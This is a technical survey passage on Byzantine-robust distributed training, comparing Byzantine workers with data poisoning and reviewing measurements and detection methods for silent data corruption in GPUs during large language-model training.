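In earlier experiments, Byzantine attacks often lowered test accuracy more than flipped labels did. The theorem shows that part of this gap can remain even with the best possible poisoning, so the weakness of label flipping as a form of poisoning may not fully explain it. The theorem doesn't show how much of the gap in those experiments comes from the effect it describes, since test accuracy also falls when training itself goes badly.

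**Nonconvex losses.** Here Boudou and colleagues prove only upper bounds. They consider SGD with step sizes of at most c/(Lt) at step t, where c is a constant, and a loss between 0 and some maximum. The bound on the instability is proportional to

(√κ + 1/((n − b)m))^(1/(c+1))

for Byzantine workers and any κ-robust rule. For poisoned data with SMEA, b/(n − b) replaces √κ. With five bad workers out of 15, even the smallest possible κ gives √κ = 1, compared with 0.5 for poisoning. With c = 1 the exponent is 1/2, so the Byzantine bound is about 1.4 times as large.

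This doesn't prove that Byzantine workers do more harm on nonconvex losses, because the true instability could be below both bounds. The step sizes also shrink much faster than the order-1/√T step sizes in the convergence theorems for worker momentum. Full gradient descent has no useful bound of this kind on nonconvex losses because the changed example affects every step, whereas in SGD it has no effect until a worker draws it.

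### Different errors and different attackers

Robust rules can be optimal and plain averaging can still succeed, because the two findings apply to attackers with different limits. Suppose 18 of 20 workers send x and two send x − a, with a = 3G. The two unusual workers may be honest or poisoned. In each rule's worse case, plain averaging ends at a squared gradient of 0.09G² and the trimmed mean at 0.11G², so the robust rule has no advantage. But a worker with an arbitrary dataset can choose a = 100G. Plain averaging then ends at 100G², while the trimmed mean discards both unusual values and ends at zero. False labels alone can't produce a gradient that far from the others if honest gradients already differ about as much as labels allow.

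The 2024 and 2026 results differ in how workers obtain their data. In the main 2024 analysis, honest workers draw new examples every round, so their loss F is the expected loss on new examples. In the 2026 analysis, Boudou and colleagues study workers that reuse a fixed dataset, so there can be a separate generalization error. Training a language model that sees most of its text only once is closer to the 2024 setting, while hospitals that train for many passes through the same patient records are closer to the 2026 setting.

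In the 2022 equivalence, the attacker designs the poisoned dataset after the honest data is given, and could design a new one if an honest example changed. In the stability analysis, the poisoned dataset must stay the same when an honest example changes, and only Byzantine workers can respond. Even without its restriction to plain sums of gradients, the equivalence therefore wouldn't imply that the two attacks have the same effect on stability.

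### Proofs of correct computation

Cryptographic proofs can limit a Byzantine worker to data poisoning. With a zero-knowledge proof, a worker can convince the server that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Each worker first commits to its dataset, so it can't change the data later. With every message, it proves that it computed the update correctly from those data and that the data lie within an allowed range. Boudou and colleagues argue that their result is the first theoretical justification for using such proofs in Byzantine-robust learning.

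Even when workers prove that they computed their updates correctly, the server still needs a robust rule, because a worker can commit to false data and compute correctly on them. The proofs don't improve the order of the error floor, which is the same for both adversaries. Their proved benefit is better stability when at least a third of the workers are bad and the loss is convex. In the example with five bad workers out of 15, stability improves by about a factor of two, which may not justify the computation needed to produce a proof for every update of a large model.

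Limiting the length of the server's update would take much less computation. In the example where SMEA returned 1.5, limiting the update to the maximum length of an honest gradient would reduce that output to 1. The attackers could still switch their messages in response to a single honest example, and Boudou and colleagues leave open how much such a limit would improve stability.

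## Chips that compute wrong answers, 2021–2026

A company that trains on its own machines and its own data can rule out most sabotage, but some of its chips will miscalculate. The Byzantine model covers these chips too. Since 2021, operators of large data centers have published measurements of such faults, which can be used to check how well the model fits.

### How a chip fails without an error message

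A storage system at Facebook was losing files because one machine sometimes computed a file's size as zero before decompressing it, then skipped the file as empty. The machine's logs showed no errors, but Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced the fault to a single core of one processor. Core 59 always returned 0 for the integer part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵².

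In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Dixit and colleagues list several causes. A design flaw may appear only in a rare operating state, or a signal may arrive slightly too late. Some transistors are weaker from manufacture but pass the factory's tests, then fail weeks or months later. Others wear out with use.

Error-correcting memory misses most of these faults. It stores check bits with each value, which usually let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. But if a processor computes 2 × 3 = 5, the memory stores the 5 with check bits that match it, so a later check finds nothing wrong.

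In 2021, Facebook reported that its tests had found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count*. They called such cores "mercurial" and noted that a small change in a program could greatly change how reliably it ran.

### How often it happens

In 2025, Meta put the rate of silent faults at about one per thousand devices. The rate of bit flips caused by radiation had earlier fallen to one per million devices. Meta attributes the increase to the denser circuits of AI chips.

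*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures for silent corruption in large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, or about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

The best recent count comes from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues ran a detector called Aegis during 35 million GPU-hours of ordinary training (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so an operator without such a detector would have missed most of them. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in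 the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

Testing new chips thoroughly would not solve the problem. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into use, while 40% appeared after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them increasingly often.

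### Training on machines known to be defective

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and compared each with a healthy one. They made the software fully deterministic, so any two healthy machines gave identical results and every difference came from a fault.

They first compared single operations inside a language model, copying the correct values onto the defective machine after each operation so that errors could not spread. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of operation were wrong, while on another machine, fewer than one in 100 trillion were. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than a thousand.

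Next they let errors spread through a whole training step and compared the resulting gradients with the correct ones. The largest error on any machine was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient. On the median machine, the largest error in any step was 0.8%.

The last experiments left errors uncorrected. Over 2,500 steps of training from scratch, the loss was almost the same on all machines, but the parameters on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one. One faulty machine matched the healthy one exactly for 450 steps, then made its first error and drifted as fast as the others. Most machines drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others. This suggests that training itself amplifies any small difference, and that the drift does not measure accumulated damage.

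Fine-tuning experiments support this reading. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions. Models from defective machines usually scored about as well as those from the healthy machine, and their answers differed from the healthy machine's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But two of the 90 models ended with zero accuracy. Both came from a machine whose gradient error had never exceeded 0.4% in the earlier experiment, so measuring error over a few thousand ordinary steps reveals little about the worst error a machine can make.

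The experiments ran each model entirely on one defective machine. In a large run, the same machine would contribute only a small part of each update.

### Which errors do the damage

Real faults come and go unpredictably, so other researchers create faults on purpose. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on a single GPU.

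The effect depended on which bit they flipped. Training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping a digit bit changes a number by at most half its value. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.001 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁵. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did the most damage.

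The loss also depended on how often faults occurred. Without faults, a model with 60 million parameters reached a loss of 4.30 after 1,000 steps. The loss was 7.38 with faults in every step, 4.77 with faults in one step out of 10, and 4.33 with faults in one out of 100. Faults in one step out of 1,000 had no measurable effect. All of these rates are far higher than those in real clusters.

An error that barely changes the loss at first can still do lasting harm. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted different parts of two small language models and compared the immediate change in the loss with the change at the end of training. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word. The model converts them into weights between 0 and 1, so even a huge error can't produce a huge number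 later in the computation. Errors in most other parts caused larger jumps in the loss, which then faded.

These experiments chose which values to corrupt and how. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, instead simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-center GPU and recorded the corrupted values. Of 600 million such values, 51% were zero and 48% were ordinary numbers with some wrong bits, mostly among the low-order digits. Only 1% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the code for an invalid result. Exponent flips are therefore a worst case rather than a typical one. The share of zeros may be lower in real training. The simulated programs started with memory full of zeros, so a fault that stopped a result from reaching memory left a zero there, whereas in real training it would leave an older value.

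### Large outliers or small steady errors?

Defective GPUs can produce both small and large errors. When Zheng and colleagues multiplied matrices on three defective GPUs, one gave errors below 0.001 and another gave errors above 10,000. Errors can also vary widely on a single GPU. Lei and colleagues repeated the same multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, and the wrong answers were close to zero, very large with the wrong sign, or infinite.

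Ma and colleagues report the length of the gradient errors but not their direction, so it isn't known whether hardware errors add up the way errors in a time-coupled attack do. But even if the direction never changes, an error of 5.1% slows training by only about 0.3%, according to Ajalloeian and Stich's bound for errors proportional to the gradient.

Ma and colleagues measured errors relative to noisy mini-batch gradients, which do not shrink to zero near a stationary point. A steady error could therefore leave a floor of about 0.051²σ², or 0.0026σ². If only one worker in 100 is faulty, averaging divides its error by 100 and this floor by 10,000. By comparison, in *A Little Is Enough* a fifth of the workers attacked together, each shifting its vector by about σ.

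For plain gradient descent, rare large errors are the main danger. Small errors are a greater concern with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so an error that is small overall can cause a large update to a parameter whose gradients are normally tiny.

### How well the Byzantine model fits

As the Byzantine model assumes, errors can take almost any value, come from particular devices, and recur on the same devices. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every confirmed incident on the GPU where it had occurred, though doing so took anywhere from seconds to days. One GPU passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. A record of each device's behaviour is therefore useful against faulty chips, as it is against attackers.

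The Byzantine model's assumption of malicious intent is too pessimistic for defective chips. A defective chip doesn't see the other workers' gradients or adjust its errors to them, and two defective chips are unlikely to make the same mistake. If five machines repeat a long computation and only two results match exactly, those two are almost certainly right, even though three of the five machines erred. If the faulty machines were controlled by colluding attackers, the two matching results could be false.

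In other ways, the fault model is too optimistic. It treats a worker as one machine, but a large neural network doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy runs on many. A single faulty chip can spoil its copy's entire gradient. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and each copy uses 100 chips, about 10% of the copies contain a defective chip. If each copy uses 1,000 chips, 63% do, which is more than any aggregation rule can tolerate. Most defective chips compute correctly at most steps, so the share of wrong gradients at any one step is much lower.

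The model also assumes a trustworthy server that receives n separate vectors, which large clusters don't have. They usually use all-reduce, in which chips pass partial sums to one another, each adding its own values, until all of them hold the total. Some network switches also do the additions. As a result, no machine collects the separate gradients that a median or Krum would compare.

Finally, a fault can corrupt what a machine stores as well as what it sends. To save memory, operators often have each chip update only one part of the parameters and send the result to every copy of the model. If that chip miscalculates, every copy receives wrong parameters, as if the server were Byzantine. A faulty gradient can also stay in a worker's running average. If the average puts a weight of 0.1 on the newest gradient, and one gradient is a million times too large, the average takes about 110 rounds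 to return to its normal size, even if the chip never makes another error.

### Clipping and alarms

Most language-model training already uses gradient clipping, which shortens the averaged gradient to a maximum length, often 1, if it is longer. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, clipping prevented the worst failures. Without it, one huge gradient made Adam's estimate of gradient size infinite, so the updates became zero and training stopped.

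Clipping the averaged gradient limits its length but keeps its direction, which a large error can control. Suppose 99 copies of the model send (1, 0) and a faulty one sends (0, 1,000,000). The average is (0.99, 10,000), and clipping it to length 1 gives about (0.0001, 1), which is almost entirely error. Clipping each copy's gradient to length 1 before averaging would give (0.99, 0.01) without comparing copies. This is similar to centered clipping. An infinite gradient causes a different problem, because clipping divides by an infinite length and sets the whole gradient to zero. Adam then updates the parameters using only its running average of past gradients, so the step uses nothing the chips just computed.

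Alarms on the loss or the gradient norm add almost no overhead but miss most faults. When Zheng and colleagues corrupted values during training, an alarm on the loss caught 16% of the faults, on average 127 steps late. Altenbernd and colleagues instead check for sudden changes in the size of Adam's updates and repeat any step where one occurs. In a 60-million-parameter model, faults about once every 100 steps raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The method also removed the damage in models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

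However, they switched the faults off while repeating a step. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that gave a wrong result in every replay of the same work, and others that did so in only one replay out of 100 million. If a fault recurs every time, repeating the step on the same chip may reproduce the error and make it look like a correct result, so the second run should use another machine.

### Replaying a run

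SDCHunter, a system by Zheng and colleagues, repeats the work on other machines after engineers notice something suspicious, such as a jump in the loss. In one case, six of ten runs from the same saved model had such jumps, each at a different step, which a software bug would be unlikely to cause.

Replay requires identical machines to give identical results, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of all additions and messages, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01%.

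The system then works in two stages:

1. It splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of chips. If the halves disagree, a third set of machines shows which one is wrong. This takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes without the suspect machines within an hour.
2. It compares every intermediate result on the suspect machines with those on healthy ones, until it finds the first operation that differs and the GPU responsible.

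Standard offline tests did much worse, with three of them finding 37.5%, 30% and 20% of the defective GPUs. SDCHunter found all of them, but the comparison probably used the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter itself had identified, so that score means little. The standard tests were also at a disadvantage because ByteDance tests GPUs before training and removes those that fail. Lei and colleagues say this is why a manufacturer's test found only two of their eight faulty machines, although an earlier report had put its success rate at 70%.

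Closer monitoring can hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues recorded more intermediate values, two of their defective GPUs made errors less often, apparently because the recording changed the timing of the computation. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they synchronized machines more frequently.

### Checksums and results computed twice

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. To check C = AB, the chip adds up each row of C. It also adds up each row of B and multiplies A by the resulting column of sums. The two answers must agree. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums of 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If the chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 94 instead of 93,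 revealing the error. For large matrices, the check takes far less computation than the multiplication.

Checksums regularly flagged errors on only one of the 15 defective machines that Ma and colleagues tested. Many errors were smaller than the rounding error the test must allow for, and some may have occurred outside matrix multiplications. Computing the checksums may also have made faults rarer by leaving the chips less busy.

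Lei and colleagues had more success with Aegis, which computes its checksum before the GPU rounds its results. A GPU multiplies bfloat16 numbers but adds up the products in a 32-bit format and rounds only the final sum. Checking before this rounding makes Aegis sensitive to errors about 10,000 times smaller. Checksums computed after rounding located no faults in production.

Aegis also checks computations that training already performs twice. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results and compute them again for the backward pass. On a healthy chip, the two results are identical, so Aegis compares their fingerprints. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. One was a memory fault in which a stored value changed by a single bit without triggering the error-correcting code.

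| Defense | Extra running cost | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on loss or gradient norm | almost none | found 25% of known defective GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Alarm on update size, then repeating the step | about 1% | removed the damage from injected faults (Altenbernd and colleagues) |
| Replay after an alarm | under 4% | found 91% of injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Checksums and repeated results, partly sampled | 0.86% | found 18 incidents in production (Lei and colleagues) |
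| Computing everything twice | about 100% | detects a mismatch but does not show which result is right |
| Computing everything three times | about 200% | corrects one wrong result out of three |

### Redundant gradients

Tung and colleagues give the overheads in the last two rows as standard for detecting and correcting errors through duplication. DRACO, the 2018 method that a reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* had mentioned, applies the same idea to Byzantine workers. In its simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2b + 1, and every worker in a group computes the same gradient. At most b workers are Byzantine, so the correct gradient has a majority in every group. The server recovers exactly the gradient it would have had without attackers, so there is no error floor and no need for assumptions about gradient noise or differences between workers' data.

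The method takes 2b + 1 times as much computation for every gradient, which is the threefold increase in the table for b = 1 and a 21-fold increase for b = 10. Handling hardware faults doesn't require the worst-case version. If 99 copies form 33 groups of three, the method can correct up to 33 faulty copies as long as no two are in the same group. But even tripling the computation is hard to justify for faults that occur once a week, when less than 1% of extra time is enough to catch many of them.

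Ma and colleagues suggest a form of redundancy that takes less computation, in which one spare copy of the model repeats the work of a different worker at each step. With 100 workers, this adds 1% to the computation and checks each worker once every 100 steps. A worker that errs at every step is caught within 100 steps, but one that errs in a random 0.1% of steps would go unnoticed for about 100,000 steps on average.

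### Why strangers are harder to check

An operator that owns the data can repeat any computation, because it has the same examples, saved model and software. Correct results match bit for bit, so gradient noise can't mask an error. The operator also doesn't need to know what a normal gradient looks like, so it doesn't flag an honest worker for having unusual data.

A server in federated learning can't check a participant's result by recomputing it, since it never receives the data. In training runs over the internet, the data may be public, but participants use different kinds of chips that round differently, so results from two honest participants may not match exactly. A dishonest participant can also compute correctly whenever a check seems likely, or return under a new name after being caught. By contrast, an operator can identify a defective GPU by its serial number and remove it permanently.

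### What robust aggregation would cost

An operator could still replace the average with a robust rule as a further safeguard. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters trains on 10,000 chips, with each of 100 copies of the model running on 100 chips. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient is 800 gigabytes. Sending all 100 gradients to a single server would transfer 80 terabytes per step, taking about 27 minutes at 50 gigabytes per second.

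Coordinate-wise rules don't need a single server. Each chip holds 8 gigabytes of its copy's gradient, and the same part is held by 100 chips, one in each copy. These chips can split the work so that each collects all 100 values for 1% of the part's coordinates, computes their median or trimmed mean, and sends the results to the others. Each chip sends about 16 gigabytes, the same as in a common form of all-reduce, but the operator would lose the reduction in traffic from switches that add up gradients on the way. Even Krum is practical in this arrangement, since its roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations take well under a second when spread over 10,000 chips.

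The choice of rule affects the noise more than it affects network traffic. If gradient noise is Gaussian, the median of 100 values is about as noisy as the average of 64, so the operator would lose roughly the benefit of 3,600 chips. A trimmed mean that drops only the highest and lowest value in each coordinate increases the variance by only about 0.4%. It protects against one faulty copy but not against several at once, leaves the faulty chip in the cluster, and does nothing about errors in stored parameters.

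Comparing workers is useful even when the operator keeps the plain average. In Xia and colleagues' method, each worker measures how much the typical size of its values changes at certain points in the network. The system compares this number with the median for the other workers and repeats the step if one worker stands out. It computes the queries and keys twice, because this comparison would miss errors there. In tests on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the whole method added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time and kept training close to a run without faults. Aegis similarly compares workers' checksums to give an early warning. Of its 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs that engineers confirmed as faulty, and six came from a single GPU whose fault no offline test could reproduce.
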